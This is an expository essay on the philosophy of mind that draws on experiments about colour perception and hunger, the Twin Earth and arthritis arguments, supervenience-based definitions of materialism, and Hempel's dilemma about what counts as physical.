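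Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels, neuroscientists in Tübingen, studied those later stages to find out whether different people's brains respond to colour in the same way. According to *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing* (Dolan 2025), fifteen adults lay in a scanner that measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They first watched a black-and-white checkerboard pattern move across the visual field, and the researchers used these scans to compute how activity in one brain corresponds to activity in another. The participants then watched expanding rings in red, green or yellow, at two levels of brightness. A computer program trained on some participants' colour responses could identify the colour a new participant was viewing significantly more often than chance, without any colour data from that participant. Individual patches of cortex also tended to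 respond most strongly to the same colours in different people, in early visual areas as well as some later ones.

The University of Tübingen's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing* (2025) concludes that brains represent colour far more uniformly than scientists had thought. That seems fair for three colours and fifteen people, though the researchers did not test blue, which the visual system processes differently. However, the program predicts which ring was on the screen, not how its colour looked to the participant. If red looked to one participant the way green looks to another, but their brains responded alike, the predictions would be just as accurate. Bannert accepts this and says the mapping from neural processes to conscious vision "may still differ wildly across people".

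### Hunger

Hunger depends on the state of the body, apparently through its effects on the brain. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, contains cells called AgRP neurons, named after a protein they make. Hormones that vary with the body's energy stores regulate these cells, and going without food makes them much more active, according to *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016).

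Aponte and colleagues (2011), in *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training*, tested whether activity in AgRP neurons is enough to make an animal eat. They gave these neurons in mice a light-sensitive protein, so that light would switch them on. Switching on only 800 of them made the mice eat voraciously within minutes. The response grew with the number of cells, the rate of the flashes and the length of the stimulation. The mice ate but did not drink, and they needed no training. Stimulating a neighbouring group, the POMC neurons, made mice eat less and lose weight. AOCS's *How to control eating behavior--in mice* reports that mice with genetic defects that shut off the POMC pathway still overate when their AgRP neurons were switched on. This counts against the hypothesis that AgRP neurons work only by blocking the "stop eating" signals of the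 POMC neurons.

All of this is evidence about eating, and a mouse might eat voraciously without feeling anything like hunger. Betley and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, tested for the feeling more directly by checking whether mice like having their AgRP neurons active. The mice avoided activation of these neurons and came to prefer flavours and places associated with silencing them. This is roughly what one would expect if the activity is unpleasant, as hunger pangs are.

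In the 2016 paper on hunger neurons, the researchers concluded instead that activity in these cells makes food more rewarding. They switched the cells on briefly before food was available, and the mice went on to eat intensely for tens of minutes after the stimulation had stopped. So neuroscientists who agree that AgRP neurons drive eating can disagree about whether a stimulated mouse is escaping something unpleasant or finding food unusually attractive. Both interpretations are based on the behaviour of mice, which cannot report how they feel.

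The drug semaglutide mimics GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite. Blundell, Finlayson and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of once‐weekly semaglutide on appetite, energy intake, control of eating*, gave it to 30 adults with obesity in a randomised, double-blind trial. Each participant took semaglutide for 12 weeks and a placebo for 12 weeks, in random order, with a break of five to seven weeks between. Twenty-eight completed both periods. At the end of each period they ate a standard breakfast at the clinic and, five hours later, as much lunch as they wanted. On semaglutide they ate about 35 per cent less at lunch (2,378 kilojoules against 3,634) and about 24 per cent less across lunch, the evening meal and snacks combined.

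The participants also rated their hunger, fullness, satiety and how much they expected to eat, each by marking a line 100 millimetres long. The researchers combined the four ratings into one score:

appetite suppression = [satiety + fullness + (100 − hunger) + (100 − expected eating)] / 4.

Someone who marks 30 each for satiety and fullness, and 70 each for hunger and expected eating, gets an overall score of 30. Before breakfast, scores were significantly higher on semaglutide than on placebo, meaning less appetite, while nausea ratings were similar. The rise in the score after breakfast did not differ significantly between the two.

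The kilojoules measure behaviour and the marks on the line are reports, and the researchers infer hunger itself from the two. The inference is sensible, particularly since each participant served as their own comparison, but it assumes that a person's 60-millimetre mark stands for the same feeling in both periods, which may not be quite true after someone has lost five kilograms. Side effects were also more common on semaglutide and may have let some participants guess what they were taking. Novo Nordisk, which makes the drug, paid for the trial and employed several of the authors.

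A 2026 review, *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists and Weight Loss*, calls semaglutide's effects on hunger ratings consistent but often small. *Changes in Eating Behavior and Food Preferences After Semaglutide or Tirzepatide Initiation* describes a study where ratings differed from placebo at week 20, but not significantly at weeks 40 and 60. Even so, a change in body chemistry can alter both how much people eat and how hungry they say they are, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that hunger is independent of the body.

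### Thoughts and the world outside the head

The outside world seems to affect colour experience and hunger only through its effects on the body. In the 1970s several philosophers argued that what a person thinks about depends more directly on their surroundings. Hilary Putnam gave the best-known example in *Meaning and Reference* (1973) and expanded it in *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975).

Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and lakes is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. XYZ looks and tastes the same as H₂O and quenches thirst, and the people there, who speak English, call it "water". In 1750 no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth at that time and has a counterpart on Twin Earth, Twin Oscar, who matches him in appearance, feelings and inner monologue. Yet Oscar's word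 "water" applies to H₂O and Twin Oscar's applies to XYZ. Putnam concludes that meanings "just ain't in the head", because what goes on inside a speaker does not settle what the speaker's words apply to.

One might object that in 1750 "water" applied to any clear, drinkable liquid, so both men's words covered both substances. Putnam replies that when someone explains the word by pointing at a glass and saying "this is water", they mean that it covers whatever is the same liquid as most of the stuff that people around here call water. People may need centuries to find out whether two samples are the same liquid. If Oscar had visited Twin Earth and called its lakes "water", he would have been making a mistake he had no way to detect.

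Putnam also gives more ordinary examples. He says that he cannot tell an elm from a beech, and that his concepts of the two trees are exactly the same. His word "elm" still applies to elms and his word "beech" to beeches, because he relies on other people who can tell them apart. He calls this the division of linguistic labour. Most people who buy gold rings likewise rely on a few experts who can test for gold.

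Putnam's argument is about words, and he says that the two Oscars are in the same psychological state, so extending the argument to thoughts takes another step. Suppose Oscar and Twin Oscar consider the same glass of H₂O, and each thinks what he would express by saying "that is water". Oscar's thought is true and Twin Oscar's is false. If two thoughts about the same glass differ in truth, they must differ in content, meaning what they represent as being so. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Tyler Burge's essays, *Foundations of Mind*, says that Putnam's slogan is misleading for this reason. The thoughts are in the two men's heads, but they are different thoughts, partly because of what is outside.

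Twin Earth is an imperfect test of supervenience because Twin Oscar cannot be an exact physical duplicate of Oscar. Human bodies are mostly water, and Twin Oscar's body contains XYZ instead. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, avoids this problem by keeping the same man on Earth and changing only the people around him.

1. A man has many true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it is worse in his wrists than in his ankles. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. He accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.
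2. Imagine that the man had the same physical history from birth, heard and spoke the same sounds, and felt the same pains, up to the moment when he tells the doctor his fear. The only difference is that in his community doctors and dictionaries use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh.
3. In the imagined situation he has no beliefs about arthritis, because neither he nor anybody he learned from has a word that means arthritis. The belief that he expresses with "I have arthritis in my thigh" is a different belief, and it may well be true.

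Burge concludes that the man's thoughts differ between the two situations although everything inside him is the same. An opponent can reply that the man had a private concept all along, covering both joints and thighs, and was wrong only about what the English word means. His thoughts would then be the same in both situations. The man's response to being corrected counts against this reply, because he gives up his view about his thigh. If the opponent were right, he should say instead that his view was correct and that he had used the wrong word.

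If the arguments succeed, the content of thoughts does not supervene on the brain alone, or even on the whole body. Frances Egan describes Burge's conclusion this way in *Must psychology be individualistic*. Content may still supervene on the brain together with its surroundings and history. History matters because a spaceship might carry Oscar to Twin Earth overnight. When he asks for water the next morning, he is presumably still thinking of H₂O, the substance he learned the word from, though the only H₂O near him is in his own body.

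### Narrow content

Internalists, who think that the mind is fixed from the inside, usually answer by distinguishing two kinds of content. Wide content depends on the surroundings, and the two Oscars differ in it. Narrow content is whatever exact duplicates must share. Putnam had already drawn a similar distinction between psychological states. Being jealous of someone is a wide state because it requires that the other person exists. The narrow version would have to be a kind of jealousy that one could feel towards someone imaginary.

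In the 1980s, Jerry Fodor and others developed an account of narrow content as a rule that takes a setting and yields a wide content. Oscar's concept of water yields H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, and so does Twin Oscar's. The two men therefore share the rule and differ only in where they apply it.

The main argument for narrow content comes from the explanation of behaviour. If both Oscars are thirsty, both reach for the glass, and it would be odd for psychologists to explain the same movement in two ways because of a chemical difference that neither man could detect. The main difficulty is saying what narrow content represents. "There is water in the glass" is too specific, because it refers to H₂O, and "there is clear, drinkable liquid in the glass" uses words that may themselves have wide meanings. If narrow content is only a rule, it does not seem to be true or false until someone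 supplies a setting, which makes it an odd thing to believe. Putnam thought restricting psychology to narrow states was worthwhile only if those states explain one another fairly well by themselves, and he took three centuries of failure as strong evidence that they do not. Jacquette (2016), in *Thoughts on Twin Earth*, reopens the question by separating trying to refer to something from succeeding.

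Materialists can leave this dispute open, because the two situations compared in each example differ physically. Earth's lakes contain H₂O, while Twin Earth's contain XYZ. In Burge's two situations, doctors make different sounds in front of different patients, and dictionaries contain different marks. Neither example refutes global supervenience, because a counterexample would need two physically identical worlds that differ in what somebody thinks. The examples do refute the narrower claim that a person's intrinsic physical properties fix all of that person's thoughts, but materialism does not require that claim. They also don't support materialism, since a dualist can accept both Putnam's and Burge's arguments.

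### What the experiments can show

Supervenience requires that whatever is physically the same is mentally the same. In most of the experiments on colour and hunger, researchers change a physical condition, such as which cones absorb the light, and look for a change in experience or behaviour. A positive result means that this physical difference makes a mental difference, but it does not follow that every mental difference comes with a physical one, as supervenience requires.

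Testing supervenience directly would mean putting someone in exactly the same physical state twice, which nobody can do with a living brain. The nearest substitute is to repeat a trial, but the results never agree perfectly. The same person's colour matches vary between trials, and someone on a steady dose of semaglutide will not give the same hunger rating every morning. Scientists attribute these differences to physical differences they did not measure. They have good reason to, because better measurements often reveal a cause, but in these experiments researchers assume that explanation from the start.

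The experiments therefore support the claim that mental and physical states vary together in a lawful way in the cases studied, which are a few colours, the desire to eat and reports of appetite. Materialists and most dualists both predict this. The experiments cannot by themselves show that the connection holds with metaphysical necessity, because every subject lives under the actual laws of nature. A materialist may add that it is simpler to suppose that no extra laws link brains to experiences, but a dualist can accept all the data and dispute this appeal to simplicity.

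## Materialism stated as a supervenience claim

Since most dualists accept lawful links between brain and mind, a definition of materialism has to include something that they deny. It should also leave out anything that materialists themselves don't believe, which turns out to be the harder condition to meet. The usual starting point, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is roughly this:

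*Any possible world that is a physical duplicate of our world is a duplicate of it in every respect.*

Comparing whole worlds lets materialists avoid the seemingly simpler claim that physicists' theories mention every natural property that anything in our world has. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis objected to that claim because our brains might share some natural property X with immaterial spirits in other worlds. Physicists would have no reason to mention X, because for our world it is enough to mention the property of being both X and physical. A materialist shouldn't have to deny that X exists.

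### What each part of the definition is for

The definition mentions our world because materialism is supposed to be a truth about the world we live in. Lewis first tried "any two worlds that are physically alike are alike in every respect", but rejected it because it would make materialism a necessary truth. Most materialists think that a world full of spirits is possible, but that ours is not one.

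"Possible" has to mean metaphysically possible. If it covered only worlds with our laws of nature, Chalmers's dualism would count as materialism, as Roche points out in *Physicalism and Supervenience*, because on Chalmers's view those laws include the psychophysical laws. Lewis noticed that the restriction to our laws also makes the claim too strong. If our laws allow spirits that have no effect on anything physical, then some world with our laws has such spirits and is physically just like ours. Materialism would then be false just because our laws allow such spirits, even if there were none.

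A physical duplicate must share our basic physical laws as well as our particles and fields. Both Chalmers and the philosopher Frank Jackson include the laws, and Roche uses a mousetrap to show why they matter. A mousetrap must be able to catch mice, and whether a spring and a metal bar can do that depends on the laws. Likewise, if a state is hunger partly because of what it causes, whether a creature is hungry depends on the laws.

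Roche infers from this that the metaphysical and nomological versions of the claim are equivalent if materialism is true. In that case, all the basic laws are physical and fix the other laws, so every physical duplicate of our world obeys all our laws, and the two versions cover the same worlds. Roche thinks this is a defect, because the height of a tower seems to depend on the physical facts more directly than being a mousetrap does, and neither version captures the difference.

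Materialism also requires strong global supervenience, on which every pairing of two worlds' inhabitants that matches them physically also matches them mentally. Suppose the woman in the kitchen is hungry and her neighbour is not. In a physically identical world, her double feels full and the neighbour's double feels hungry. Weak global supervenience permits this swap because the two worlds contain equally many hungry people. But materialists think the woman's physical state and surroundings determine whether she is hungry.

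Intermediate global supervenience requires only that some pairing matches the inhabitants both physically and mentally. This rules out that exchange but permits another in a perfectly symmetrical universe, where the woman has an exact counterpart in the other half, with exactly similar surroundings. Physically, either of them could be paired with either of their doubles in a duplicate universe. The intermediate form therefore allows one to be hungry and the other full, with these states swapped in the duplicate. Read strictly, the starting definition is no stronger than this, since two worlds are duplicates if at least one pairing matches them in every respect. To get the strong form, we have to add that every pairing that matches the physical facts also matches all the other facts. Nothing suggests that our universe is symmetrical, so the addition matters more for the definition than for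 any actual person.

Leuenberger's objection about swapping numbers does not undermine the strong form if materialism concerns only concrete things. Alter and Howell (2022) adopt this restriction in *Physicalism, supervenience, and monism*.

### Ghosts and ectoplasm

The starting definition still has a serious fault. Imagine a world exactly like ours except that it also contains some pure experience that interacts with nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience Physicalism* calls this stuff "epiphenomenal ectoplasm". That world is a physical duplicate of ours but not a duplicate in every respect. If the definition is right and materialism is true, the ectoplasm world is impossible. Materialists usually don't want to say this, because they deny only that such things exist, not that they could have existed.

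Philosophers have proposed three main repairs.

Lewis (1983) defined materialism as the claim that, among worlds without natural properties *alien* to ours, no two differ without differing physically. A property is alien to our world if nothing here has it and it is not a combination of natural properties that things here do have, so the structure of a molecule that never forms here is not alien. He assumed that, if our world is materialistic, any world with ghosts must contain some alien natural property, which excludes ghost worlds from the comparison. Unlike the other two repairs, his also compares worlds that are physically unlike ours with one another.

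In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), Jackson states materialism in terms of *minimal* physical duplicates. A minimal physical duplicate of our world is exactly like it in every physical respect and contains nothing more than it must to be so. Materialism is the claim that every minimal physical duplicate of our world is a duplicate of it in every respect. A world physically like ours but with added ectoplasm is not minimal, since a world could be physically like ours without any ectoplasm.

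In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers still considered every physical duplicate of our world but required less of them. He took materialism to be the claim that each duplicate has all of our world's positive properties, though it may have others as well, such as those of a ghost. A property is *positive* if whatever has it in one world still has it in any larger world that contains the first as a part. Being hungry is positive, but being the only hungry person is not, because a larger world could contain another hungry person. As he explains in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, materialism does not require the physical facts to guarantee a negative truth, such as that nobody has a certain kind of experience.

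All three repairs still make materialism incompatible with the possibility of zombies. A zombie world has no alien properties and adds nothing to our world, yet it lacks the woman's hunger, which is a positive feature of our world.

### Blockers

A ghost would add something to the world, but other non-physical things might take something away. Hawthorne (2002) drew attention to these, now called blockers, in *Blocking Definitions of Materialism*. *A note on the definition of physicalism* gives the example of a benevolent angel whose spell changes nothing physical but stops anyone from feeling pain.

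Suppose that a certain brain state brings pain unless a blocker, such as a nonphysical angel, is present, and that blockers are possible but our world has none. Whether materialism can be true of our world then depends on how it is defined. Consider a physical duplicate of our world in which an angel blocks our pains. On Jackson's definition, this possibility is compatible with materialism, because the angel is an extra and so its world is not a minimal physical duplicate of ours. It is also compatible with materialism on Lewis's definition, provided that the angel has some alien natural property. On Chalmers's definition, materialism is false, because a physical duplicate of our world lacks our pains.

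Hawthorne thought that materialism should count as false in this situation. Leuenberger replied in 2008 that materialism is compatible with blockers, and he used them against the zombie argument. He suggested that when we seem to imagine a zombie, we are really imagining someone whose experiences are blocked by something non-physical. The possibility of such a person would not refute materialism.

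Anyone who grants that ghosts are possible must accept that the physical facts about our world do not rule them out, so a complete description of the world must add that nothing else exists. The dispute about blockers is over whether this addition may also help to fix whether somebody is in pain. In terms of Kripke's image of God creating the world, Leuenberger's view is that God has nothing more to create after the physical facts but must still refrain from creating an angel. Materialists who think that a brain state is sufficient by itself for pain object that this concedes too much.

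*A note on the definition of physicalism* contains an argument that Jackson's definition cannot support Leuenberger. It starts from inverted colours.

1. Suppose some world is physically just like ours, but the woman's double has the experience of green where she has the experience of red.
2. A physical duplicate of our world then need not contain her red experience, since it could contain the green one instead. Nor need it contain the green one.
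3. So the inverted world contains something more than it must and is not minimal. By the same reasoning, neither is our world.
4. If zombies are impossible, every physical duplicate contains some such optional experience, and there are no minimal physical duplicates at all.
5. "Every minimal physical duplicate of our world is a duplicate of it" is then true in the empty way that "every unicorn in the kitchen is hungry" is true. But materialism is false, because the physical facts do not fix how the tomato looks.

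The remedy is to add that our world has at least one minimal physical duplicate. But this also makes materialism incompatible with the possibility of blockers. If the angel is possible, a physical duplicate of our world need not contain our pains, so our world contains more than a physical duplicate must.

Leuenberger understands "minimal" differently. He counts one world as no bigger than another if every fundamental fact of the first also holds in the second, and a physical duplicate as minimal if no other physical duplicate is as small. The reply is a dilemma. If facts about experience are not fundamental, our world and the inverted world have the same fundamental facts, so neither is smaller than the other. If facts about experience are fundamental, our world's pains are missing from the angel's world, so our world is not the smaller of the two. Some painless world then counts as minimal,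 and materialism is false. Leuenberger assumes that any two worlds differ in some fundamental fact, which would rule out the inverted world, but that assumption is very close to what materialists are trying to state.

In the table, "Yes" means that, on that definition, materialism can be true of our world even if the world described is possible.

| Possible world | Starting definition | Lewis | Jackson | Jackson, with the remedy | Chalmers |
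|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zombies | no | no | no | no | no |
| Inverted colours | no | no | yes, if zombies are impossible | no | no |
| Ghosts | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Blockers | no | yes | yes | no | no |

Chalmers's definition and the amended version of Jackson's agree in every row, which is some reason to trust them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, how to treat blockers is still an open question. *Physicalism UnBlocked* (2020) argues instead that blockers only restate a familiar objection to supervenience definitions and need no separate treatment.

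### A contingent claim that contains a necessity

Let P be the complete physical description of our world, together with the statement that there is nothing further, and let T be the complete description of our world. If materialism is true, P entails T. If one particular statement entails another, it does so necessarily, so materialism may seem to be a necessary truth.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy resolves the puzzle by pointing out that it is contingent which statements describe our world. If my aunt's favourite statement is "the tomato is red" and my uncle's is "the tomato is coloured", the first necessarily entails the second. But the claim "my aunt's favourite statement entails my uncle's favourite" is contingent, because she might have preferred another statement. Similarly, "the physical truths entail all the truths" may be true of our world and false of a world with ghosts.

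This does not let a materialist dismiss a zombie world as simply a world where materialism is false. Everything in that world could be physical, so materialism could well be true of it. But if a zombie world is possible, our physical facts could have held without our experiences, so materialism is false of our world.

### Does materialism require supervenience?

Philosophers disagree about whether supervenience is enough for materialism, but nearly all think materialism requires it. In *Physicalism without supervenience*, Zhong (2021) rejects this requirement and lists only a few others who do, including Leuenberger and Barbara Montero.

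Montero (2013) describes a world whose chemical or biological properties are fundamental and only contingently connected to its physical properties. Its mental properties are nothing over and above its other properties. Another world with the same physical facts might lack the biological properties, and therefore minds, so the mental does not supervene on the physical. But traditional dualism is false in Montero's world, and Montero concludes that materialism is true there.

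One can reply that materialism requires more than the falsity of dualism about the mind. It is a claim about everything, and fundamental biological properties seem to refute it as surely as ghosts would. One can also count chemical and biological properties as physical in a broad sense, which restores supervenience on the physical. Both replies seem good, so Montero needs a sense of "physical" that excludes biological properties but still allows materialism to be true of a world where they are fundamental.

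Zhong argues by analogy with causation that mental states can depend on physical states that do not necessitate them. A flame depends on the striking of the match that causes it, but the strike does not make the flame metaphysically necessary, since under other laws the same strike would produce nothing. If Zhong is right, materialists could accept that zombies are possible without giving up materialism.

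Dualists like Chalmers also accept that the mind depends on the brain by contingent laws. Zhong needs a dependence that differs in kind from the one in Chalmers's psychophysical laws, and the parallel with causation does not provide that difference.

Alter and Howell also argue that materialism requires supervenience because it is a form of monism, the view that all concrete things belong to one fundamental type. If everything is nothing over and above things of one type, then fixing those things should fix everything else. Anyone who denies that materialism requires supervenience must therefore either show that monism does not require it or deny that materialism is a form of monism, which Alter and Howell warn risks changing the subject. Zhong could still deny that whatever is nothing over and above things of one type is fixed by them. But if the physical facts leave open whether anyone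 has experiences at all, it is hard to see what it means to say that experiences are nothing over and above the physical.

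## What counts as physical

Every version of materialism that uses supervenience compares things that are physically alike, so its content depends on what counts as physical. Mass and charge are clearly physical properties, and being haunted by a ghost clearly isn't one. Fundamental biological properties are a harder case, and Montero's claim that materialism could be true in a world that has them depends partly on whether they would count as physical.

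### Hempel's dilemma

The obvious definition of physical properties, as those physicists' theories describe, leaves open which theories count. Eighteenth-century physicists wrote about "caloric fluid", and physicists will no doubt revise today's vocabulary too. The philosopher Carl Hempel raised this problem in 1980 against a claim about language, which he attributed to Otto Neurath of the Vienna Circle, that the language of physics could serve for all of science. Gyenis (2025), in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, stresses that Hempel was not discussing what exists. Geoffrey Hellman turned the problem against materialism in general in 1985, and Andrew Melnyk named it "Hempel's dilemma" in *How to keep the 'physical' in physicalism* (1997).

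The Australian philosopher Daniel Stoljar, in *Hempel's Dilemma*, sets out the argument roughly like this:

1. If physical properties are by definition those that current physics describes, materialism is false.
2. If they are by definition those that an ideal, finished physics describes, we don't know what materialism claims.
3. They are by definition one or the other.
4. So either materialism is false or we don't know what it claims.

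The first premise relies on current physics being incomplete. Ney (2020) points out in *The Fundamentality of Physics* that physicists do not know what makes up dark matter, about 85 per cent of the mass in the universe. Suppose it has a fundamental property F that no present theory mentions. Materialism allows for properties that current physics does not list, such as being a kangaroo, as long as the listed properties fix them. But nothing listed fixes F, so two worlds could match in every listed property and still differ in F. Materialism would then be false for a reason that has nothing to do with minds.

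The second premise covers the worry that nobody knows what a finished physics will contain, and the separate worry that materialism becomes true by definition if "physics" just means whatever theory finally explains everything. Noam Chomsky suspected that people would stretch the word "physical" to fit any successful explanation, as they did for gravity and massless particles.

Wilson (2005), in *On Characterizing the Physical*, thinks both worries are exaggerated. Physicists study the most basic things, so even without knowing their final list, we could ask whether everything else is nothing over and above what is on it. She worries instead that the list might include conscious subatomic particles. Materialism would then count as true even if experience were a basic ingredient of the world, which materialists deny.

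Stoljar rejects the third premise. Jean Buridan, a medieval philosopher, held that someone who throws a stone gives it "impetus", which keeps it moving until air resistance and gravity wear the impetus down. Nothing has impetus, so neither current physics nor a true finished physics describes it. But impetus is surely a physical property, and a world that worked as Buridan thought could be entirely physical. Stoljar concludes that a definition of "physical" should specify what kind of theory counts as physical instead of picking out one theory.

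This seems right about the word "physical", but a materialist may not need a definition that general. Spurrett (2001), in *What Physical Properties Are*, argues that someone making a claim about the actual world only has to specify the physical properties found in it, or even just some of them. Impetus is not one of those properties, but the materialist still has to say which of our world's properties count as physical.

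### Trusting current physics

Melnyk accepts the definition in terms of current physics and denies that this is a serious problem for materialism. In *From Materialism to Physicalism*, he argues that endorsing a scientific hypothesis only means thinking it more probable than any rival anyone has formulated. To use invented numbers, a materialist might give materialism a probability of 20 per cent, each formulated rival 5 per cent or less, and leave the rest to theories nobody has thought of. Materialism would then probably be false but still be the best hypothesis available.

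Wilson objects that even 20 per cent is too high. Current physics includes both the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity, which are inconsistent with each other. Taken strictly, current physics therefore has probability zero, and so does a materialism that assumes it is true and complete. She thinks scientists accept such theories as being on the right track. But to say how close a theory is to the truth, we need a better theory to compare it with, which means appealing to future physics again.

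Lewis tried to avoid both horns of the dilemma. He expected future physicists to finish the inventory of fundamental properties "in the same distinctive style", with any undiscovered ones belonging to very small things that come in large classes of exact duplicates. He also expected living and dead matter, sentient and insentient, to share the same fundamental properties and laws. This rules out a special ingredient found only in brains, so his materialism isn't empty. Ney doubts that physics is so close to completion, given how little physicists agree about dark matter and quantum gravity.

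A narrower claim avoids most of this difficulty. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart proposed that, for biology and the philosophy of mind, we can state materialism in terms of present-day physics, because future discoveries are unlikely to change our understanding of the brain. Bokulich (2011), in *Hempel's Dilemma and domains of physics*, similarly argues that mental processes occur well within the range of conditions where current physics is reliable. The nature of dark matter, for example, probably makes no difference to whether someone is hungry.

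This answer seems the most useful for the question about the mind, because the claim that her hunger supervenes on properties like mass, charge and the electromagnetic field already has a definite meaning, and a dualist can deny it. But it is no longer a claim about everything. It could also turn out false just because brains depend on some undiscovered quantity that is no more mental than charge.

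### Materialism as an attitude

Ney's answer, in *Physicalism as an attitude* (2008), is that materialism is an attitude rather than a doctrine, an oath to decide what exists solely by what current physics posits. An oath is neither true nor false, so the incompleteness of physics cannot refute it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the attitude is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a materialist. Lucretius was a materialist long before there was any physics to follow. If physicists in the year 3000 had to add irreducible minds to their theories, someone who kept the oath would believe in them. Ney imagined this second case herself, and replied that the attitudes that define materialism and dualism could still differ even if they led to the same beliefs in that case.

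In her 2020 paper she bases the attitude on the claim that the explanations of physics, taken as a whole, are broader, deeper and more precise than those of any other science, though not complete. This justifies relying on current physics and expecting it to improve. That is a sensible research policy, but it leaves open whether the physical facts fix the mental facts. Someone could follow it and still think that a zombie world is possible.

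### Rocks, planets and conscious particles

Another approach starts from examples instead of theories. On this view, a property is physical if it is the sort of property that rocks, planets and other obviously physical objects have, or that their parts have. Paul Snowdon compares "physical" to words like "water". We apply "physical" to tables and stones, and find out by investigation what they fundamentally have in common.

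The standard objection comes from panpsychism, the view that mind is found throughout nature. If the particles in rocks were conscious, consciousness would be a property of the parts of rocks, and so would count as physical. Materialism might then be true even if the basic parts of everything were conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that every definition by example has this weakness. If we define "red" as the colour of blood, we wrongly imply that anyone who thinks blood is green doesn't understand "red". That is a fair defence of the method in general, but a definition of materialism should help us classify views such as panpsychism.

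### Not fundamentally mental

A third group defines the physical partly by what it excludes. In *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism*, Montero and Papineau (2005) take "physical" to mean "not *sui generis* mental", that is, not mental in a basic way of its own. They can't use "not mental at all", because a materialist who thinks that hunger is a brain state thinks it is both mental and physical.

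Their critics Carl Gillett and Gene Witmer argue that Hempel's dilemma returns because the evidence that nothing *sui generis* mental moves our bodies comes from physiology. If the evidence depends on current physiology, which is incomplete, the claim is probably false, and if it depends on future physiology, that science might include minds. Montero and Papineau reply that they rely only on the fact that physiologists have looked for a long time without finding a special mental force, not on physiologists having found every cause of bodily movement. *The Via Negativa* (2010) objects that this inductive support begs the question in favour of materialism.

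Wilson combines the negative condition with a positive one. Something is physical if current or future physics treats it at least approximately accurately, and it is not fundamentally mental. Montero thought it odd to trust physicists about everything except fundamental mentality. Wilson argues that the negative condition also excludes fundamental moral and aesthetic properties, because they presuppose minds.

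Janice Dowell rejects the condition that nothing physical is fundamentally mental. She thinks conscious quarks seem incompatible with materialism only because we find it incredible that physicists would ever discover them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a world whose fundamental properties are both mental and physical, and says a definition should not rule out such a world. Wilson's best reply is that the mind-body problem was always partly about whether mentality is fundamental. If "physical" covers fundamental mentality, one of the main alternatives to materialism becomes a version of it.

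### A vital force and a wider base

Scientists explain hunger with hormones and nerve cells rather than quarks, which raises the question of whether the mind supervenes on physical, chemical and biological properties together. Philosophers often use "physical" in a narrow sense, for the properties that physicists describe, and in a broad sense, which also covers whatever is nothing over and above those properties. Melnyk needs the broad sense because physics has no term that means "elephant", so the claim that everything is physical in the narrow sense is plainly false. Elpidorou, in *The Character of Physicalism*, adds that even the narrow sense need not be limited to particles, since physicists also study solids and stars.

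Let N be the narrowly physical properties, W the wider set that adds chemical and biological properties, and M the mental properties. If M supervenes on N, it also supervenes on W, because things that match in every W-property match in every N-property. The converse needs the assumption that chemical and biological properties supervene on N. Everything in W then supervenes on N, so for any transitive form of supervenience, M supervenes on W if and only if it supervenes on N.

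The assumption could have been false. Vitalists believed that living things have a special principle, sometimes called *élan vital*, that lifeless matter lacks. Suppose that they had been right, that N does not fix which bodies have this vital force, and that nothing feels hungry without it. Imagine two bodies that match in every N-property:

| | N-properties | Vital force | Hungry |
|---|---|---|---|
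| First body | the same | yes | yes |
| Second body | the same | no | no |

The bodies differ in a biological property, so they are consistent with M supervening on W, but they show that M does not supervene on N. If the vital force is not physical, materialism is false in this world, even though no mental difference is possible without a physical, chemical or biological one. So the claim that M supervenes on W expresses materialism only if the physical facts fix the biological facts.

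The vital force also tests the definitions well, since it is neither mental nor described by current physics. If "physical" just means "not fundamentally mental", the force is physical and vitalism becomes a kind of materialism, which seems wrong. *The Negative Characterisation Of Physicalism* objects more generally that the negative definition fails to exclude non-physical things other than minds. Wilson's double condition does better, unless future physicists adopt the force. If it moved particles according to exact laws, they might add it to their list, as earlier physicists added electromagnetism. It is hard to say whether they would then have discovered a new physical force or refuted materialism.

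### Defining the physical by structure

Chalmers is sympathetic to a definition of the physical that would survive changes in physics. In *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies*, he describes structuralism about the physical as the view that we can best understand the physical world in structural terms, which are those of logic and mathematics and perhaps also terms for laws, causes and the relation of part to whole.

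Newton's physics shows how this works. The force on an object is its mass times its acceleration, and two masses attract each other with a force

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. To remove the word "mass", we say that there is some quantity *X* such that the force on an object is *X* times its acceleration, and two objects attract each other in proportion to the product of their *X*s. Mass is whatever quantity plays this role. Doing the same for force, distance and every other physical term leaves only a pattern of laws and quantities. Einstein replaced Newton's laws, but his theory also describes such a pattern, so on this definition both theories are physical.

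Stoljar objects that the definition is too strict, because physicists seem to tell us about mass, energy and electrons, not just about a pattern that something fits. He also adapts an objection that Max Newman raised against Russell. A purely logical and mathematical description gives us almost no information about the world except how many things it contains, since any large enough collection can be arranged to fit the pattern. Stoljar thinks that if we add laws and causes, we learn only the world's size and causal structure. Chalmers replies that many philosophers of science accept that we learn nothing more from physical descriptions. He himself thinks our ordinary idea of space also involves the experiences space causes in us, though he says we can define a purely structural substitute.

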